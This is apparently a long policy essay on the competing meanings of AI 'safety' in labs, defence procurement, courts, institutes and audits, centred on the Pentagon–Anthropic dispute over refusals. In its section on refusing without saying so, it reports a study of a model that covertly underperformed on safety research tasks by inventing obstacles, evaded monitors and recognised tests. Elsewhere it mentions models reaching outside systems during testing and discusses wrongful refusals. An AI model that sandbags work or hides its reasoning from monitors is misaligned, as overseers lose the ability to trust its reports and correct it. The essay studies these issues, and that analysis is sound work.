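| If reviewers object | The program has to deal with the objection, or a senior official has to accept the risk | Anthropic decides what to do |
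| What the public sees | Usually very little | The whole review |

METR's access has varied. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, its internal review and interviews with staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

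More access changed what METR found. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR had extensive private data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders cannot fully check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Because of the redactions, the earlier, lightweight review was easier for outsiders to assess, although its reviewers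 had seen much less evidence.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

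The charge about authority is right, but the one about closeness is harder to judge, because METR published a harsh review that Anthropic could have vetoed. Weapon safety boards also lack an auditor's independence, since they belong to the armed services that want the weapons. Their advantage is that a program manager cannot dismiss them.

Even with a weapon safety board's powers, METR would have no agreed standard for deciding when to reject a Risk Report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A weapon safety board, by contrast, can check a program's hazard log against MIL-STD-882E and identify missing entries.

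## Is a refusal a safeguard or a defect, and who decides?

METR can only advise Anthropic, whereas the Pentagon is a customer that also has state power. In February 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its models, and the dispute went to two federal courts.

The dispute between Anthropic and the government was about refusals, but "refusal" can mean different things. Convoy-planning software that returns no route because its mine reports have expired is working properly, but most officers would call it broken if it returned no route because the request mentioned ammunition. A company can also refuse to sell a model for some purpose, which doesn't by itself make the model decline anything. Anthropic refused in this way, but the government's case relied partly on the fear that Claude itself would refuse requests.

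### Two limits and a deadline

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on documents the outlet sued to obtain, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to forecast the risks of future models, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise".

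Government agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. After 18 months of vetting, it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work with the limits in force.

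That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every limit before Claude could go on GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract, which left them little room for compromise.

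Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

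On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. His formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Both sides said they opposed both uses. According to the local radio station WFMD, the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Part of this agreement was in wording only. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, whereas Amodei thought some of it was legal, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. The larger disagreement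 was over who would decide which uses to allow.

### What each side meant by "safe", "reliable" and "risk"

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, which is a moral and political objection. On weapons, he wrote that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that "puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He added that Anthropic had offered to help make the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

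In his argument about weapons, Amodei treats safety as a defence engineer would, as a matter of whether a component can do a particular job under battlefield conditions and who gets hurt if it can't. He had told Michael in an earlier email that the limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Such an assessment is also close to the risk forecasting the Pentagon had hired Anthropic to do.

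Amodei's statement does not include a failure rate or define an acceptable one, and a program manager could not enter "not reliable enough" in a risk matrix. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its view came from training and testing, so it may have had figures. Publishing any such figures would have made the argument much harder to dismiss as ideology.

The other participants used the same words for different dangers:

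| Who | Words | Nearest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 26 February | Some uses are beyond what today's technology can "safely and reliably do" | Accident risk and engineering reliability |
| Hegseth, 27 February | Anthropic's terms will never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives" of troops | Protection of US forces, which a refusal could endanger |
| OpenAI, 28 February | It keeps control of its "safety stack" | Safeguards against misuse |
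| Michael, 2 March | Anthropic's demands would make the Pentagon "accept significant operational risk" | Equipment that may be unavailable when needed |
| Appeals court, 25 September | The Pentagon was unsure that Claude "would perform as needed and intended" | Reliability, with a refusal counted as a failure |

Michael's memo justifying the designation has the least to do with engineering. He treats the risk as rising when Anthropic insists on its terms, and again when the company becomes "increasingly hostile" in the press. Neither changed the model, so neither made Claude more likely to choose a mined road. Michael was assessing whether he could depend on the supplier. A buyer can reasonably worry about that, but the usual remedy is to find another supplier.

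### One designation falls and the other stands

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which define the risk differently. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, among other things. The second definition doesn't require an adversary, so it is easier to apply to an American company that nobody calls an enemy.

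Challenges to the two designations went to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. Her order, reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, begins with Anthropic's position that Claude is "not ready for safe use" in the disputed roles. On 27 August she struck down the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

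Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Judge Lin found no evidence for this. Once the military has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model, and cannot see what users type. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could no longer trust a company that criticised it in the press. Judge Lin ruled that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated the First Amendment. She also thought Michael's "very close" email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

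The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current operation had then left the Pentagon unsure of the model. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

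Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He reasoned that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI for years, and that it acted only when Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation.

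Katsas had a point about predictability. Anthropic trains Claude to follow broad principles, so nobody can list in advance every order it might decline. But the evidence for this came from the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model in the one incident that Judge Lin describes, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The two disputed limits existed only in a contract, so they could not have shut anything down. Tests of Claude Gov on military requests would have been better evidence, and the Pentagon already tests each new version before approving it.

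The operation is a weaker example than it sounds. An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it while talking to a software vendor, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael's account of a December meeting supports the government's case better. Anthropic's leaders reportedly said there that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, a commander might have had to phone a company during a battle.

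Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, complaining that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress had described different threats. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation under the 2018 act remained in force. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

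### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The first two roughly match Anthropic's limits, but the contract language is looser than the red lines.

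The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. Anthropic refused essentially the same term.

Under the weapons clause, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause forbids nothing in cases where no rule requires human control. DoD Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, so the gap between the clause and the red line is real. The clause on other high-stakes decisions has the same condition.

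On testing, the laboratory's contract adopts the defence meaning of safety. It cites the directive as requiring "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the military fields AI in a fully or partly autonomous system, to show that it works as intended in realistic conditions.

The first version of the agreement barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the parties added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", and applied this to commercially bought data, the example Amodei had raised four days earlier. The word "intentionally" matters because Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans "than the user intended".

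**Policing.** The military may use the system for domestic law enforcement only as far as the law allows.

OpenAI relies on more than these clauses. It runs the models on its own cloud service with a "safety stack" that includes classifiers, and has security-cleared staff working with the government. The stack and the testing clause would catch different failures:

| Failure | Would the safety stack catch it? | Would the required testing catch it? |
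|---|---|---|
| A soldier asks for help making a nerve agent | Probably | No |
| An analyst tracks an American through many harmless-looking queries | Perhaps, if somebody examines the pattern | No |
| A weapon mistakes an ambulance for a military truck | Probably not, because identifying vehicles is permitted work | Yes, if the trials include ambulances |
| A targeting system repeats an out-of-date record, as may have happened at Minab | No | Only if the clause covers that system and the trials include old records |
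| The convoy planner picks a mined road | No | Probably not, because an advisory planner is not part of a weapon |
| A filter blocks a lawful request during an attack | No, because the stack causes this failure | Only if testers leave the filters on and nobody changes them later |

Neither part does much to help the convoy, which still depends on the Pentagon's ordinary safety engineering. The last failure in the table is awkward for the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. OpenAI says it will be "running and updating classifiers", so the system that passed the trials may differ from the one in use a month later. The Pentagon agreed to give OpenAI this kind of control over a deployed model only days before Michael's memo wrongly accused Anthropic of having it. The Pentagon could fairly reply that OpenAI had at least accepted the government's right to use the system for any lawful purpose, but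 that would make the dispute mainly about authority and much less about whether the model would work.

OpenAI also says that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a copy of the model on board. That claim is too strong, because a drone with a working data link can take instructions from a distant computer. Still, a company that runs the service has a chance of noticing misuse. Anthropic had no way to see how the military used Claude. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in the Minab strike, he said he did not know.

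OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's standards even if the law changes. The published text supports this for the directive, which it cites by date, but the ban on directing weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without giving a date. In a memo to his staff, Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". That was harsh, given that Anthropic had relied on a contract it could not enforce. Outsiders cannot judge whether he was right, because the government redacted the whole "System Oversight" section from the copy of OpenAI's contract it gave to The Intercept.

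### "Minimal refusal rates"

The same lawsuit produced a version of OpenAI's contract that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. On a separate page, signed on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to a contract version with the same number.

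The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation, and days later said that the document "was not the final version". An OpenAI spokesman said the company had rejected the language and never agreed to it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI, which does not rule out that it appeared in an earlier contract that has since been replaced. Neither side has released the full contract.

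It is fairly clear that the Pentagon asked for such models, because OpenAI itself says the department proposed the wording. It is still unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed. A later version, dated 27 February, has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, told the outlet that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model". It could also mean something more modest, such as a model that will discuss explosives with a bomb-disposal team. It is a poor specification either way, because it leaves open which refusals to minimise.

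Suppose military users make 100,000 requests a year, and a model should refuse 100 of them, such as requests for help with nerve agents. It refuses 90 of those, and wrongly refuses 1% of the 99,900 legitimate requests, or 999. If better training cuts that rate to 0.1%, about 100 wrongful refusals remain alongside the 90 correct ones, so nearly half of all refusals are ones the military wants. Cutting total refusals further would increasingly remove useful ones. A better contract would set separate targets for wrongly refusing legitimate requests and wrongly helping with forbidden ones.

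### Refusing without saying so

A model can also pretend to attempt a task instead of refusing it. On 4 November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done this with some safety research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then compared matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the task description presented the work as capabilities research, but about 10% when it was presented as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

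The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the problem. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful work, but OpenAI could not identify the exact cause.

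An army has good reason to fear careless work from an AI system more than open refusal. Suppose the convoy planner is reluctant to carry out 20 of every 1,000 requests. If it refuses them openly, officers plan those routes by hand, with an error rate of one in 2,000, and an average of 0.01 convoys drive onto mined roads. If it instead returns careless routes, and one in 50 crosses mines, the average is 0.4. Even if the approving officer catches half of the bad routes, the remaining 0.2 is 20 times the average under open refusal. The officer also has no reason to check those 20 routes more carefully than the others.

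Hidden underperformance is also much harder to detect. The army can recognise a problem from a single open refusal, but testers would need about 490 independent graded items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have no reason to make the comparison unless they already suspected the problem.

Other ways of catching it have become weaker. In September OpenAI said that Astra-class models could follow testers' instructions to evade its monitoring of their written reasoning, although Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Transformer, a publication about AI, adds that Astra recognises when people are testing or monitoring it.

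OpenAI's study covered safety research, so it does not show that Astra would do worse work for an army. But a model with ethical doubts about safety experiments might also have them about war. "Minimal refusal rates" therefore call for caution, because training that punishes open refusal without removing the underlying reluctance could teach a model to hide that reluctance. Nobody has shown that this happened with Astra. An army could test for hidden reluctance by asking for the same routes twice, once to carry rice to a refugee camp and once to carry shells to an artillery unit, and comparing the results.

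### What would settle the dispute

Whether a refusal is right, whether it is predictable, and who has authority over it are separate questions. A refusal can be right even if the commander did not expect it, and wrong even if the company announced it years in advance.

For autonomous weapons, trials could settle much of the question of whether a refusal is a safeguard or a defect. The Pentagon would state the error rate it could accept, and testers would run the model in realistic engagements against an enemy trying to deceive it. If human crews attacked the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, the model would need about 3,000 varied engagements without an error to show that it was no worse. If it passed, Amodei's argument about reliability would fail, though people could still object to machines making the decision. No trial could settle the argument about surveillance, because a model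 that assembled perfect files on millions of Americans would threaten their privacy more than one that made mistakes. Congress could settle part of that argument by deciding whether agencies may buy Americans' data without a warrant.

Measuring predictability is easier. The army needs a fixed version of the model, with its filters on, and a large set of lawful requests like those it expects to make. If 3,000 of them produced no unexpected refusals, the army could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. A night that takes 20 requests would then have at most about a 2% chance of an unexpected refusal. The vendor should also list what its model will decline and give notice before changing it. By this standard, Anthropic's two limits were quite predictable because they were written in the contract, though their boundaries were less so, since somebody has to decide when a weapon counts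 as fully autonomous.

The question of who decides is partly settled, since Hegseth, Amodei and Judge Lin all accepted that the Pentagon can choose another vendor. The courts still have to decide whether the Pentagon can also exclude a company that refuses its terms from its contractors' military work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) says uncertainty arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Khlaaf is also uneasy about private companies making decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations", including how to design the guardrails.

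If decisions about autonomous weapons and purchased data belong to the state, Congress could make them by passing a law. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, whereas Anthropic's limits covered only its own models. The Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI by the end of the day the deadline expired.

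## How the ambiguity affects policy, funding and hiring

Most officials come across the word "safety" in an agency's name, a budget or a job title, and few will face a laboratory in court, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. They have to work out which kind of safety is meant, and if they guess wrong, a convoy planner could end up with an excellent audit but no hazard log. However, it is also easy to blame the ambiguity for decisions that politicians would have made anyway.

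### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "explore all the risks", according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess frontier AI risks. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

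Kyle insisted in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he said in a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that the new name better reflected what the team had "always focussed on", and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. In 2024, however, the institute had counted systemic discrimination as relevant to safety, so its official remit did shrink, though he may well be right about how most of the staff spent their time.

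Outsiders disagreed about whether the change narrowed or broadened the institute's work, because they focused on different parts of it. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute worried about the loss of work on bias. The OECD says the renaming broadened the institute's mandate to cover cyber threats and hostile uses of AI.

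Kyle also warned in his statement that risks might come "from the models themselves", so the institute kept working on misaligned models. The new name is misleading in this respect, because "security" suggests spies and criminals. Misalignment involves no human attacker, and Lin and colleagues would class it as safety. British government testers were still working on it in July 2026, when they tested Mythos 5.

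The American institute changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its new tasks. CAISI makes voluntary testing agreements with companies and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It compares American models with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors in foreign ones. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

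The word "demonstrable" could matter more than the new name. Testers can demonstrate that a model helps a novice with chemistry, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model would resist being switched off. An official who disliked alignment research could use the word to exclude it, while a supporter could cite the several models that broke into real computer systems in 2026 as clear evidence of a demonstrable risk.

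Carvao (2025) calls the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sees "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie is right that evaluations of dangerous capabilities survived, but Carvao's reading fits CAISI's other duties better, since it now tests companies' models and also argues against foreign rules for them. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a fatal crash in Florida drew attention to a similar conflict between promoting an industry and overseeing its safety.

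| Risk | Britain's institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Covered | Covered |
| A model acting against the people in charge of it | Covered, in Kyle's statement | Not named, but could count as "demonstrable" |
| Bias | Left to other parts of the department | Not on the list |
| Fraud and child abuse images | Covered, with a new team on criminal misuse | Not on the list |
| Backdoors in foreign models | Tests models from any country | Covered |
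| Accidents in a fielded military system | Not named | Not named |

Neither institute had been set up to deal with accidents, so neither lost that responsibility. The British partnership with defence scientists could still help the convoy. If the institute found that a model tends to hide conflicts between reports, those scientists could tell the team writing the planner's safety case. But the government promised only joint assessment of frontier AI, so this would depend on people choosing to share the finding.

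### Auditors for which kind of safety?

The word "safety" returned to American policy on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the model, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

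The first layer uses the laboratories' meaning of safety. According to Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), companies must monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models", particularly for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". These requirements closely resemble those of a frontier safety framework, and a convoy planner could meet them while sending trucks over mines every week.

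Recent events explain the choice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems. The first action by the government's AI task force also followed a laboratory incident. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman.

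The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports what the companies have now agreed to:

| What each company has promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
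| Minimum company standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A meeting of the board committee that checks compliance (a goal, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired early may be asked to advise on the standards and then have to judge them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about a firm assessing controls it helped to design, and complains that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

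The auditors' task is also narrower than judging safety, because they only have to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". A filter designed to stop 80% of attacks meets that standard if it stops 80%. A weapon safety board would also ask about the other 20% and who had accepted that risk.

Desai praises a new scheme that combines an accountants' examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. But a quarterly test could miss a version completely. Anthropic, for example, replaced Mythos 5.1 after 69 days.

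Emil Michael, who justified the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, is a vice chair of the task force. If an auditor told him that a filter works and a commander told him that it blocked a lawful request, the accord would give him no rule for deciding whether the filter was a success.

No auditor has reported under the accord yet, so its effect on defence buyers is not yet known. A program manager might reasonably take a favourable report from an "external safety auditor" as evidence that a model is safe in a military system. If the report covered concealment or prompt injection, it would be useful for the planner's hazard log, but it would provide no evidence about mined roads. Desai wants every report to state what the auditor examined and what was excluded, which would prevent much of this confusion at almost no cost.

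### What the American defence act asks assessors to measure

Congress gave the Pentagon its own assessment duties in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a naval officer's study of how the services buy AI, describes the main provisions. Section 1533 required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to assess and oversee AI models. The team must write a department-wide framework covering performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use.

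For the convoy planner, the performance standard could set how often it may choose a mined road, and the security requirements could cover false mine reports. But an assessor could record that 99.9% of routes were correct without considering what would happen on the rest. MIL-STD-882E covers severity and the rank of the official who accepts the risk, so a program needs both documents. An engineer also has to connect them by working out what an error would do, because a performance figure alone doesn't measure safety.

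Two other sections concern security. Section 1512 required a policy within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026, on threats that include jailbreaks, prompt injection, tampering and theft of models. Section 1513 calls for security standards that extend the Pentagon's existing rules for contractors. Much of this vocabulary comes from the laboratories, which worry that a jailbreak will help a user hurt the public. An army's main concern is that an enemy will use one against it.

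Courtney's main complaint is that the services have no common standard of evidence. Pentagon testers increasingly use an "assurance case", a structured argument that a system is "sufficiently trustworthy" for a particular range of uses. This is close to a British safety case. But each service decides for itself how many trials are enough, which statistical methods are acceptable and which attacks to simulate. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts engine faults and the Navy wanted to use it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's assurance case.

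Some of that repetition is justified because a turbine at sea differs from an aircraft engine. Courtney accepts that different uses need different arguments, and wants the services to agree only on what counts as good evidence. That seems right, and such agreement would also help vendors, who cannot currently tell what "assured" will mean to their next customer.

The services also have to approve software before it can run on their networks, which routinely takes three to six months or longer. In his January memo, Hegseth asked for new models to be in use within 30 days. The Army repeats the approval when software moves from an office network to the field. Repeating it is slow, but safety engineers would recognise the reason, which is that the same software counts as a different system when it is used in a different setting.

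### Europe leaves the military out

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the supplier is a public body or a private company. According to the Act's preamble, this is because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and because international law is a more suitable framework for the use of force.

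If a European army bought the convoy planner only for its own supply runs, the Act would not apply. It would cover a haulage company's version of the same software, though the duties would depend on the use. It would also cover the army's planner if the army lent it to a relief agency after an earthquake. The laboratory would still have its own duties for the general-purpose model it sells to civilians.

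The EU AI Act requires evidence about the model and about some civilian systems built on it, but leaves military systems to national ministries. An army buying a planning system for use in mined terrain therefore cannot rely on the Act to make its supplier produce documents about that system. A country can still have its own rules, as Britain does with JSP 936.

Engineers who write the civilian standards supporting the Act have little reason to consider enemies who plant false reports, and military engineers have no duty to follow those standards. The two groups' approaches could plausibly diverge, even when they are working on the same model. Suppliers would resist this, because most would rather collect one set of evidence than two.

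### What counts as safety spending

Published figures for AI safety spending are hard to compare because funders count different things:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | More than $2 billion over several years, announced in 2018 | The AI Next campaign: AI research in general, including robustness and resistance to attack |
| British government | £100 million, announced in 2023 | Starting the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute |
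| US Congress | Up to $10 million for 2024 | Setting up the American institute |
| Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving | About $40 million, offered in 2025 | Technical research on the safety of advanced models |
| OpenAI | A fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 | Aligning AI much more capable than people |

These figures can't be meaningfully added because they cover different periods and OpenAI promised computing power rather than money. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the intended team never received the promised share.

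DARPA's figure is the hardest to interpret. The agency has funded work that a safety engineer would count, such as Assured Autonomy, a programme on how to keep showing that a vehicle is safe while it learns. But its AI Next campaign also paid for research meant only to make AI more capable. The Pentagon would look like the world's largest funder of AI safety if all of AI Next were counted, but DARPA might not appear at all in a tally of grants labelled "AI safety".

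The convoy planner shows how much depends on the definition. Suppose the army spends $10 million on checking and protecting it:

| Item | Cost | Would a safety engineer count it? | Would a laboratory count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on past convoys | $4 million | Yes | No, this is capability |
| Software that blocks mined routes | $2 million | Yes | No |
| Exercises for approving officers | $1.5 million | Yes | No |
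| Tests for concealed mistakes | $1 million | Yes | Yes |
| Filters against weapons misuse | $1 million | Probably not, for this system | Yes |
| Protecting the model's weights | $0.5 million | No, this is security | Yes |

The engineer's total is $8.5 million and the laboratory's is $2.5 million, with only $1 million included in both. By switching from the laboratory's definition to the engineer's, a minister could claim to have more than tripled safety spending without paying for any more trials.

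The ambiguity also appears in real contracts. OpenAI's two-year prototype agreement with the Pentagon includes "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", according to The Intercept. In the disputed version of the contract, these were the models with "minimal refusal rates". A defence accountant could list the work as assurance, while a laboratory researcher might describe part of it as paying to remove safeguards.

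Holland & Knight reports that, from the 2028 budget, each portfolio acquisition executive must include an "Innovation Insertion Increment", money set aside for adding new capabilities and software quickly. This will make spending on speed more visible in the budget. The upgrades are supposed to fit with continuous testing, so an executive could sensibly spend some of the money on retesting. But an executive who spends it all on installing new models will have more results to show at the end of the year.

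### Fewer testers, more forecasts

One of the largest recent cuts to American safety work would not appear in any total for "AI safety". In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, about 30 times what Congress had provided to set up the civilian AI institute.

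Congress created the office in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the people buying them. Most of its budget had nothing to do with AI, but according to Courtney, it was also responsible for the Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems, which requires the government to test a model on data that the contractor did not use in training. The convoy planner needs this check because a model trained on last year's convoy records could do well in a trial on those convoys and badly on the next one.

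The cuts are documented, but worse AI testing is only a plausible result. Each service has its own testers, and some of the office's work may have duplicated theirs, as Hegseth argued. The loss would matter most when a service badly wanted a system that its own testers had doubts about.

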